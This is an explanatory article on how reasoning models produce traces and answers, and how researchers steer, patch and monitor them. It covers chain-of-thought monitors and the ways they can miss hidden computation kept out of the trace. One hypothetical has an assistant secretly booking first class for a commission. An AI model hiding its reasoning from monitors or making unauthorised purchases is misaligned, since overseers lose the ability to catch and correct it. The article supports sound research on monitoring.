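# Intervening on a model's reasoning trace versus its final answer

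## How a model produces reasoning and then an answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they reply. The final answer is everything the model outputs afterwards, including the text a user sees, tool calls, and other actions such as sending an email or running a program.

Researchers intervene on both the reasoning trace and the final answer. They rewrite a line of the trace, or alter the numbers the model computes while it writes, to see how the answer changes. They also change the answer directly. Developers run monitors, often other language models, that check the trace, the answer or both for mistakes and misconduct. Each choice of where to intervene or monitor has limits. Rewording the trace may not change the answer, and a monitor that reads only answers can catch a bad action but can't detect the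 plan behind it. Predicting these outcomes requires knowing how a model produces the trace and the answer.

For example, a traveller asks an assistant, "My train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. Will I be in time for a 16:30 meeting at the station?" The reasoning trace is "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. 14:40 plus 1 hour 35 minutes is 16:15. That leaves 15 minutes." The final answer is "Yes, you arrive at 16:15."

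### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the whole sequence so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one, appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "join to the end". The loop is the same for the trace and the answer. Only a marker, which the model has learned to emit, separates them.

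Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the solver can read the board and add a single word. The solver would write down intermediate results, but might do several sums mentally before writing one of them, and might use private abbreviations. Someone else reading the board could therefore miss steps or misread the ones that are there. To show that such misreading is possible, they imagine a program that adds ten to every number it writes down and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. The program calculates correctly, but every number it writes is wrong if taken at face value. This example shows what could happen, but it does not establish that today's models write in code, and their training on human text makes that less likely.

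### The residual stream and the key-value cache

Nearly all leading models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of what happens inside one. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, each layer's output stays available to later layers until one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. All these internal numbers are called activations.

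Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. At every layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value it copies to the current token. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The model can therefore still use the keys and values from its reasoning tokens when it writes the answer.

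Information can therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers, but never down. Suppose a result first appears at layer 60 of 96. Layers 61 and above can use it at later tokens. Layers 1 to 60 can use it only if the model writes it out, because a written token enters again at the bottom of the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based a case for safety monitoring on this fact in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They argue that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace, which the model uses as working memory, and that people can by default read the trace because models learn from human language.

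Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It may need to on hard tasks, where it would otherwise fail, and it may merely tend to on easier ones. The train question is one of the easier tasks. A current model can add 95 minutes to 14:40 without writing anything, so the sum in the trace may have played no part in producing the answer. Even on hard tasks, their argument implies only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace. The model could write out the innocuous steps while the incriminating ones occur only in its activations.

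The argument also depends on the standard architecture. A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before it outputs anything, so it can perform longer chains of steps without writing them down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) treats looping as a possible cause of less readable reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

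### What training does to each part

The same weights produce the trace and the answer, which differ only in their position in the text and in how developers train them. When developers train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends on the final answer alone. Training then shapes the trace only indirectly, by favouring whatever led to well-rewarded answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a trace may therefore contain things that training penalises in an answer, such as an intention to cheat, and this is much of what makes it useful to a monitor.

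The separation is incomplete, though, because training on the answer adjusts weights that also produce the trace. If training rewards answers that look good to a rater, the trace may start to look good too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several known threats, along with training directly against a monitor and accidentally including the trace in grading.

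### Two routes from the reasoning to the answer

Altering a model's activations while it writes the trace can affect the answer in two ways. The alteration may change which words the model samples, and the model then generates every later token from different text. It also changes the cached keys and values, which later tokens draw on even if the words stay the same. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) calls these the text channel and the hidden-state channel.

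Levy and colleagues hold that the cache carries nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens. That is true of an ordinary run. It stops being true once somebody has tampered with the activations, since a fresh reading of the same words would not reproduce the tampering. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* turns this into a measurement. The model writes about two options, with a steering vector (a direction added to its activations) switched on for one of them and off for the other. Then, with steering off, it chooses between them. The experimenters compute the model's preference $m$ twice, once from the original cache and once from a cache they rebuild by feeding the identical words through the unsteered model. The rebuilt cache gives the effect of the words alone, and the difference

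$$\Delta m = m(c_{\text{original}}) - m(c_{\text{unsteered}})$$

is the hidden-state channel.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) isolates the cache's effect over a very short range. The researchers altered one internal value at the position just before a model wrote a two-digit number. The first digit stayed 1, but the second changed, so that 17 became 15. The text before the second digit was identical in both runs, so the edit must have affected that digit through the cache. Swapping only the cached values between the edited and unedited runs reproduced about 54% of the shift, and swapping only the keys reproduced about 14%.

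Stored activations matter even when no one tampers with them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open models questions followed by a row of meaningless dots, or by plain counting, in place of reasoning. On small systems of equations, the filler raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% correct and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Each dot gives the model another pass through its layers in which to work on the question, though the dot itself holds no information. Levy and colleagues are still right that the model could rebuild the cache from the text.

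To test whether the answer depended on that work, Brauer and colleagues paired questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" that added the same number to different facts. They then copied the cache at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th among the second run's candidates, but it became the output in only 13% of cases, so the dots carried only part of what determined the answer. This is an example of hidden computation, which is processing in the activations that affects the answer but does not appear in the trace.

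A change made in the answer can affect far less of the output than one made in the trace. By then the cache holds the whole trace, and the change can influence only the tokens that follow it. If the assistant's answer is forced to begin with "No", the model can still draw on the stored 16:15 and may well continue "No problem, you arrive at 16:15". A change at the last word has no later tokens to affect. A change early in a long trace can grow as later steps build on it, although the model also has more chances to recheck the sum and correct it.

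### Ways to intervene and ways to watch

The simplest intervention is to edit the text of the trace. For example, a researcher can change "1 hour 35" to "1 hour 55" and let the model continue. If the model relies on that line, it will calculate an arrival time of 16:35 and answer no. If it still gives 16:15, it either corrected the error or got the time from somewhere else. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) studies edits of this kind. These edits act only through the text channel, because the model computes its activations from the new words in the normal way.

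Removal goes further and deletes the trace. Brauer and colleagues did this to the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 by supplying an empty, closed reasoning block, so the model had to go straight to its answer. If the traveller still gets a correct yes, the model did not need the written sum, though it might still have used the sum when it had one.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream as the model writes. A vector that strengthens caution might add a remark about delays to the trace, change the yes to "probably", or do both. The outcome can depend on the steered span, the stretch of tokens where the researcher applies the vector. This can be the reasoning, the answer or everything, or as little as one step. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) takes cases where a model answers correctly despite an error planted in one step of its trace, and steers the activations at that step alone. If the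 answer then becomes wrong, the model has begun to use a step it had previously ignored. A variant in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) makes a single change to the stored keys and values instead of steering the residual stream.

Activation patching needs two runs. If a second traveller asks the same question about a journey of 115 minutes, we can copy the activations at the trace tokens from that run into the first. If the first traveller's answer then flips to no, the copied activations carried the journey time. The direction of copying determines what the test can show. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies from a run with reasoning into a run that answers immediately, one token and layer at a time, to find activations sufficient to produce the right answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) copies the other way, overwriting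 the activations at the trace tokens with ones from a run without reasoning, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Because almost any overwriting does some damage, the paper also overwrites activations at randomly chosen tokens outside the trace as a control.

Some monitors read text, and others read the model's activations. A text monitor is usually a second language model that receives the trace, the answer or both. It might have to decide, for example, whether the assistant ignored a delay notice. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that using such monitors is now common practice for AI agents. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. With enough questions about trains as training examples, it could learn to predict a "yes" before the model has written a word, which no text monitor can do. However,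 a probe requires access to the model's internals and detects only the property it was trained to detect.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how far the trace reports what determined the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), an observer sees the trace and answer for one question and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different one. The trace of the 95-minute journey counts as more faithful if it helps the observer predict the model's answer for 115 minutes.

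Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, such as a mistake or an unauthorised action, from what it is shown. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions and outputs as evidence, as well as the reasoning trace. A model may therefore be monitorable for one property, or by one monitor, but not another.

A trace can be unfaithful and still useful to a monitor, or faithful and not useful. Suppose the assistant can also buy tickets, and its trace sets out the sum for the arrival time and then adds, "First class pays us a commission, so I will book that without asking." If the model already had the arrival time before it wrote the sum, the trace is unfaithful about where the time came from, but a monitor checking for unauthorised purchases still catches the booking. Now suppose the assistant picks a route because it allows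 four minutes to change trains, and its trace gives that reason. The trace is faithful, but a monitor without the information that the station requires ten minutes will approve the plan.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that a monitor can fail even when the model's activations strongly represent the reasoning in the trace. On the paper's security tasks, the monitor was a jury of language models, which performed poorly even with the reference answer. A domain expert or a code-analysis tool might have done better, so the paper recommends specifying the type of monitor with every monitorability result.

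The monitorability of reasoning models can also change. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues called it fragile, and asked developers to test for it, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Since then, models have come to rely less on written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models which predict text better after pretraining also solve more problems without a trace. In September 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, wrote that Astra seemed able to do hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" (quoted in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). Problems that once forced a model to write down its steps are becoming more like the train question, where the written sum may or may not have produced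 the answer.

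## Setting up a test that separates the two places to intervene

A researcher can test whether a behaviour depends more on the reasoning trace or on the answer by steering each one separately with the same vector and comparing the results. Many published experiments can't make this comparison because they steer everything the model writes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added a vector at every token after the prompt. They note that some of its effect may have come from the vector acting directly on the answer words, and they leave the separate test to future work.

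Suppose the traveller now asks whether to take the 13:40 train or the 14:40. Both arrive before the 16:30 meeting, but the later one leaves only 15 minutes to spare. We have a vector that should make the model more cautious, and we count how often it recommends the 13:40.

### Building the vector

The usual method is a difference of means. We collect passages in which the model is cautious and passages in which it isn't, record its activations at one layer and one chosen token in each passage, and subtract the averages:

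$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_j^{-}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_j^{-}$ are the activations from the $N$ cautious passages and the $M$ other passages. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation $h_t$ at each token $t$ of the steered span, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ should make the model less cautious.

The subtraction cancels what the two sets share and keeps everything that differs. If the cautious passages are also more formal, the vector will partly encode formality. Closely matched pairs reduce this problem. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a vector for self-doubt from 297 correct traces by the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B. He read each trace at two similar depths, just before a paragraph that opened with "Wait" and just before an ordinary paragraph. Both readings involved the same question, so most of the question's content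 cancelled.

An alternative is to train a probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 150 target behaviours in three small models. The difference of means succeeded more often on Qwen3-1.7B (19% against 11%), and the probe did slightly better on the other two. Since neither method was better on all three models, the difference of means is a reasonable default because it is simpler.

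### Choosing the layer

Researchers often steer at the layer where the behaviour is easiest to read. Cox and colleagues built a vector at every layer, measured how well each one separated "yes" from "no" on new questions, and steered at the layer with the best separation. But enough layers must also remain above that point to act on the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found a run of layers that were about equally readable and used the middle one, which left half the network to process the change. Vitenko steered about 70% of the way up. When he tried layers 18 to 30 of a 36-layer model, steering at layer 18 was too weak and layers 22 to 30 gave similar results, so the exact layer may not matter much within a broad band.

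The steering layer also limits what the test can detect in the key-value cache. Steering at layer 26 of 36 changes the keys and values only in the ten layers above it, as long as the words stay the same. If the cached keys and values have little effect in this test, they might still have a larger effect when steering is applied at an earlier layer.

### Choosing the tokens to extract from

A caution vector may work better if it is built from activations just before a cautious answer begins than from the text of the answer. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found this pattern with vectors built to make three models mention an object, adopt a tone, refuse or talk nonsense. They counted a response as a success if it showed the behaviour and was still readable. Vectors from the last token of the prompt, before any answer existed, succeeded 48% of the time on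 average, against 20% for vectors averaged over the text of answers alone.

One explanation is that activations just before a behaviour encode what the model is about to do, while later ones mostly record what it has done. Ye and colleagues tested this on tasks such as giving the opposite of "big", which the model completes as soon as it produces "small". Activations from before the answer again made much better vectors. They also removed the pre-answer direction from vectors averaged over prompts and answers together. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so these vectors had worked partly because they contained some of the pre-answer signal.

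Activations from before a behaviour also encode the question and the half-finished sentence. Ye and colleagues removed this information by subtracting the activations produced by the same ending without the instructions and examples that called for the behaviour. This raised the success rate on Gemma 2 9B to 86%, from 60% with an ordinary difference of means. All these rates come from the best of many layers and strengths, so they overstate how well every method works. The advantage of pre-answer tokens still held when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

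None of the three was a reasoning model. In a reasoning model, the recommendation comes just after the marker that closes the trace, while a cautious thought can begin anywhere inside it. A vector taken at the marker may therefore affect the answer more strongly, and one taken inside the trace may affect the reasoning more strongly. If so, the choice of vector would determine the result. We can check this by running the whole test with both vectors.

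### Choosing the steered span

*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes where an intervention acts from how it changes the activations. To compare its method with an earlier one, SEAL, it steered at the same layer and the same tokens, the paragraph breaks. Our test instead keeps the vector fixed and changes the span where we apply it.

The steered span varies widely between experiments. Vitenko steered only at paragraph breaks inside the trace, starting after 256 tokens. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) started steering after the first 5,000 tokens in one setting, so that the model could first reason undisturbed. In another, it steered for up to 128 tokens from the point where the model proposed an answer. This proposal is still part of the trace, so a study can steer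 it without steering the final answer.

The model produces the first word of the answer from the activations at the marker that closes the trace, so steering must be on at that marker to steer the whole answer and off to leave the answer alone. An error of one token could matter a lot if the answer begins "Take 13:40".

The two spans also differ in length. A trace might have 2,000 tokens and an answer 20, so steering every token at the same strength means intervening a hundred times as often in the reasoning. That comparison is fair if we want to know what happens when a developer steers one part or the other. To compare how sensitive the parts are, we could also steer 20 tokens in each.

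### Setting the strength

The same coefficient can be weak in one model and destructive in another. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used strengths of 20 to 40 on Qwen3-4B but 80 to 100 on Qwen3-8B, at the same layers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) deals with this by expressing strength as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own length:

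$$h'_t = h_t + c\,\lVert h_t\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

With $c = 1$, the added vector is as long as the activation it changes. Vitenko used this rule too.

Measuring steering strength in a comparable unit doesn't establish how much is too much. Fan and colleagues found that success rises and then falls as strength increases, and that the useful range differs between behaviours. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) checks for excessive strength by rescaling the vector to the size of a change that occurs naturally in the model, in this case the difference between seeing correct examples and seeing shuffled ones. If steering still works at that size, its effect is less likely to come from forcing the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

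We should choose the steering strength using questions that we leave out of the test. Vitenko tried 16 combinations of strength and starting point for each vector on 200 development questions. He kept four for a second round on 400 questions, chose one by a rule he had fixed beforehand, and used it unchanged in every later test. Tuning only on steered reasoning would bias our comparison in favour of intervening there, so it is safer to run every condition at several strengths and report all the results.

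### The five conditions

The test needs five conditions. The percentages in this table are invented, to show how to read a result.

| Condition | Words of the trace | Stored activations for the trace | Answer | Recommends the 13:40 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | original | original | unsteered | 30% |
| Answer only | original | original | steered | 38% |
| Reasoning only | written under steering | steered | unsteered | 62% |
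| Both | written under steering | steered | steered | 65% |
| Re-read | written under steering | recomputed without steering | unsteered | 55% |

In the "answer only" condition, we let the model write its trace normally, keep the words and the cache, and switch steering on at the marker that closes the trace. In the "reasoning only" condition, we steer while the model writes the trace, switch steering off at the marker, and keep the altered cache. In the "both" condition, we continue from the same steered trace but leave steering on.

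For "re-read", we give the unsteered model the question and the text of that steered trace. The model rebuilds the cache, as in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, and then answers. Any remaining difference from the unsteered condition must come from the text. Fan and colleagues use the same comparison to study activations. They rerun the first few steered tokens through the model without steering, so any difference between the passes comes from the intervention.

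In the invented results, steering the answer adds 8 percentage points and steering the reasoning adds 32. Of those 32 points, 25 remain when the unsteered model re-reads the trace. The words of the trace account for those 25, and the stored activations account for the other 7.

Establishing a gap of 7 points would take a fairly large experiment. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the gap is nearly 10 points with 200 questions in each condition and about 4 points with 1,000. Using the same steered trace for "reasoning only" and "re-read" usually narrows the margin, because the two conditions then differ only in their activations.

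We should also re-read the original, unsteered traces. The result should match the first row, and if it doesn't, the software itself is introducing a difference. *From Behavior to Mechanism* similarly ran its steering code at zero strength to measure any drift from the system that had produced the original responses.

Vitenko ran a version of the re-reading test on real traces. He passed 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, with and without steering, and compared the probability of every token. Steering changed the probabilities of tokens right after a steered paragraph break by a median factor of 793. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of their probabilities changed by less than about 20%. The cached activations had very little effect in this setup, so steering must have affected later tokens mainly through the words it had changed.

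This may not hold for denser steering, since Vitenko steered only 3–5% of tokens. When a vector acts at every token, each new token draws on keys and values that steering has already altered, and is then steered again. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* calls this build-up amplification. Vitenko also measured the probability of each token rather than the model's final choice, and many small changes could still alter a close decision.

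### Why the parts need not add up

In the invented results, the separate effects of 8 and 32 points sum to 40, but steering both parts adds only 35. This isn't an error, because the sum can be larger or smaller than the joint effect. Suppose the model recommends the 13:40 whenever some internal score is above zero, and that steering the answer raises the score by 1 and steering the reasoning raises it by 3. A question that starts at −0.5 switches under either intervention, so it counts twice in the sum but only once in the joint effect. A question that starts at −3.5 switches only when we steer both, so it counts in the joint effect but not in the sum.

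The effect of steering the answer also depends on the trace before it. Steering adds 8 points after an ordinary trace (30% to 38%) but only 3 after a trace that already contains arguments for caution (62% to 65%). Both figures are correct, so a study should report both.

The 25 and 7 points add up to 32 only because we measured the effect of the words first and attributed the rest to the activations. We could instead keep the original words and steer the activations behind them, as *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* does for one step of a trace at a time. If this produced an effect of 12 points rather than 7, the activations would have more influence with the original words than with the steered ones.

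Statisticians call this kind of study a mediation analysis. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses one to estimate how much of the influence of a hint in the prompt passes through the trace and how much bypasses it.

### Controls

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model and change its answer, so the basic control is a random vector of the same length at right angles to the real one. Cox and colleagues drew a new random vector for each question and found that these also changed many answers. As the strength grew, the share of changed answers generally levelled off near 50%, which is what we'd expect from a model guessing between two options. A vector that flips half the answers may therefore have no specific effect, so we need to measure how many more answers it changes than the random vector does at the same strength.

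Each span needs its own random control, because a long trace gives a random vector more chances to disrupt the model. Suppose a random vector applied to the reasoning raised the share choosing the 13:40 from 30% to 40%. Then 10 of the 32 points we credited to the reasoning would be unrelated to caution.

One random vector could be unusual by luck. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and subtracts their effects from the effect of the real vector. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) uses 20 and counts how many do at least as well as the real one. If $k$ of $n$ do, the p-value is

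$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

With 20 vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. With five, it is 1/6, so five vectors are enough to estimate a baseline but too few for a result to reach significance in this kind of test.

A random direction probably corresponds to nothing the model uses, so beating one is a fairly easy test. A direction for an unrelated concept is a harder test. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which steers models towards or away from calling a tool, tried a true/false vector from a logic task with activations of similar size, and it changed no decisions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* also calls for a vector that pushes the other way. In our case, a vector for boldness should make the model recommend the 14:40 more often.

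We also have to count malformed responses. On competition mathematics, Vitenko's steering made Qwen3-1.7B switch into Chinese in 37% of attempts. At a higher strength, a much larger Qwen3 model reached its length limit 39% of the time. Cox and colleagues also got more responses with no readable answer as they increased the steering strength.

Dropping these failures can inflate a result. Suppose that out of 100 steered responses, 40 recommend the 13:40, 30 recommend the 14:40 and 30 never reach an answer. The vector then seems to produce caution in 57% of the responses that reach an answer, but in only 40% of all responses. A study should report all three counts for every condition, especially since steering the reasoning has more chances to break something. Fan and colleagues had a language model sort every response into three similar groups: no effect, success and incoherent.

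Steering can damage a model's choices while leaving its text fluent. Tak and colleagues found that a fear vector, at high strengths, made the model's choices less responsive to the sums of money at stake. We could catch the equivalent by including journeys where the 14:40 would get the traveller in two hours early. If the model still picks the earlier train, it is no longer responding to the timetable, and we shouldn't count its answer as caution.

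### A direct comparison in *Sparks of Rationality*

Tak and colleagues published a partial version of this test in January 2026. They gave Qwen3-4B a series of economic choices, such as one between a guaranteed sum and a gamble worth up to 15% more or less on average. Without steering, the model nearly always chose the option that was worth more. Steering it with emotion vectors changed this. The fear vector, for example, made the model more reluctant to gamble, as fear does in people.

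In their main experiments, Tak and colleagues steered every token the model generated. In a follow-up, they steered only the reasoning trace, not the answer, at a strength of 40. The shifts in risk preference and in how the model weighed probabilities and losses were broadly the same. Some details changed, but leaving the answer unsteered did not reliably weaken the effect. They suggest that much of the influence on the model's choices passes through the trace.

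That is probably right for these tasks, but the follow-up has only two of the five conditions. Without "answer only", we can't tell how much effect steering the answer alone would have had. In the invented table, "reasoning only" at 62% and "both" at 65% would be just as close if "answer only" had scored 60%. The gambling prompts also told the model to repeat one option word for word, which left few answer tokens to steer. 40 was also the top of the range that worked well on this model, so steering the thinking may have left little room for further shift.

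The follow-up has no re-reading condition either, so the effect could have come from words expressing fear in the trace or from the altered activations cached with them. Vitenko's result supports the first explanation, but Tak and colleagues steered every token of the thinking, which could make the cache matter more.

The balance may also vary with the behaviour. For refusals, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the trace and the activations jointly carry the decision in one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

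## What steering the reasoning changes, and what it leaves alone

Steering reliably changes how often a model expresses doubt, how long it reasons and when it stops. It is much less reliable at making the reasoning correct. A steering vector could make the travel assistant check its sum three times or not at all, but it wouldn't supply the train's arrival time.

Most of the experiments below steered every token the model generated, so they can't always show whether the answer changed because the trace changed.

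### Doubting, backtracking and testing examples

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studied the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller open models to imitate its large reasoning model R1. These models wrote about twice as many sentences per response as ordinary models (27.6 against 14.4). They also used a larger share of their sentences to express uncertainty, test examples and backtrack, which means abandoning one approach for another.

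The researchers built a vector for each behaviour from traces on 500 tasks, from logic puzzles to scientific reasoning. GPT-4o labelled the sentences by behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers took the mean activation over its sentences, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the mean over the full traces. They then steered three models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common.

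This shows control over how often the behaviours appear in the text. Venhoff and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were right, and their limit of 1,000 tokens per response probably cut off many traces before they reached an answer. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours both when they built the vectors and when they tested them, so a vector that only added text GPT-4o labels as backtracking would have scored as well as one that made the model reconsider.

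### What a backtracking vector represents

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against the simplest explanation of how a backtracking vector works, which is that it makes the word "Wait" more likely and the model then continues from that word. The researchers compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the base model it came from, Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to predict text. They ran both models on the same reasoning traces and built a backtracking vector from each model's activations at layer 10. The best tokens to use were those 8 to 13 positions before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

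The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction.

The direction therefore can't represent backtracking itself, or at least not in a form that any model would act on. More likely, the base model already represents something that tends to come before backtracking, and the reasoning model learned during training to respond to it by reconsidering. Ward and colleagues suggest the direction represents a more abstract concept but don't identify the concept. It could be something like "this step looks doubtful", which would help a base model predict what people write next.

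Ward and colleagues converted the base model's layer-10 vector into word preferences and found that it did not directly favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at producing backtracking. The layer-10 vector must therefore work through the processing in later layers.

The direction is probably only one of several signals that trigger backtracking, since it was active throughout the traces and didn't reliably indicate when the model was about to backtrack. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though less than the vector did, so part of the vector's effect may be a general response to disturbance. The result comes from a single pair of models, and the steering tests counted the words "wait" and "hmm" rather than actual changes of approach.

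Other base models respond much better to reasoning vectors. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which a base model writes the text while a reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models would choose different next tokens, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to pick one of 5 to 15 behaviours, such as checking a result. The hybrid then adds the vector for that behaviour to the base model's activations.

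For four reasoning models trained from base models by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. For four distilled models, they closed only 11% on average, and the hybrid for Ward's pair closed essentially none of it. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones, but they acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may work less well on distilled models. Under either explanation, a vector that works in one model may do nothing in a closely related one.

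### Thinking speed and length

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a vector from short and long responses to the same maths questions. Adding it made each step more concise, and subtracting it produced more checking and backtracking. The table gives their results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the vector added and subtracted at equal strengths.

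| Model | Faster: accuracy, tokens | Unsteered: accuracy, tokens | Slower: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.4%, 10,943 | 52.5%, 12,451 | 55.4%, 15,145 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.8%, 8,000 | 69.2%, 10,680 | 73.8%, 14,255 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.2%, 12,192 | 76.7%, 13,627 | 78.7%, 15,192 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8%, 14,131 | 75.0%, 14,754 | 75.4%, 15,910 |

Slower reasoning was more accurate in all four models, but the gains were small and the exam has only 30 problems. With eight attempts at each problem, the largest gain, 4.6 points, is 11 more correct responses out of 240. Across all the models and benchmarks in the main comparison, slowing the model down added 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on the steering strength. There were exceptions, such as QwQ-32B on the 2025 exam, where speeding up the model raised its accuracy from 65.8% to 67.5%.

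Extra length can't fully explain the gains. Lin and colleagues also lengthened responses by adding "Wait" at the end. This took the 32B distilled model to 11,323 tokens on the 2024 exam, but its accuracy slipped to 68.3%. Adding "Wait" only prompted the model to look again, whereas steering changed how it worked throughout the trace.

Varying the speed within a trace may also help. Lin and colleagues tried a version that slowed down at difficult passages and sped up elsewhere. It estimated difficulty from how much the predictions of earlier layers differed from those of the last layer. Averaged over four models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.3 points and token use fell by 8.6%.

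Under strong steering, length no longer reliably shows how much reasoning a model has done. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered models towards or away from the state in which they finish reasoning. At strengths up to 0.4, length changed but accuracy moved by only about 1%. Above 0.8, the models began to loop, so the extra text no longer reflected useful work. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) found a group of layers where steering changed thinking length almost linearly, but steering too strongly made the text incoherent. Steering neighbouring layers as well increased that risk.

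A steering vector meant to remove unnecessary checking may also remove useful reasoning, because reflective and ordinary passages differ in content, position and trace length. *Reflection Steering* (2026) separated the reflection signal from these differences and cut reasoning tokens by an average of 16.9% across six combinations of model and task.

### The influence of the opening words

Some apparent control over reasoning may come from the first word of the trace. Lin and colleagues noticed that the shortest traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B usually began with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". They then made the 7B and 32B models begin every trace with "To", without steering. Responses became 5.4 and 3.3 times shorter, respectively, but accuracy fell to 60% and 68% of its original level.

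Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found the same word when they examined vectors trained to improve reasoning. They trained a single vector at one layer with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems and keeping the model's own weights unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained.

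A vector at the last layer can only make some words more likely than others, because no later layer processes it. This one mainly favoured "To" as the first word of the response. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt without steering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and both the vector and the word had weaker effects.

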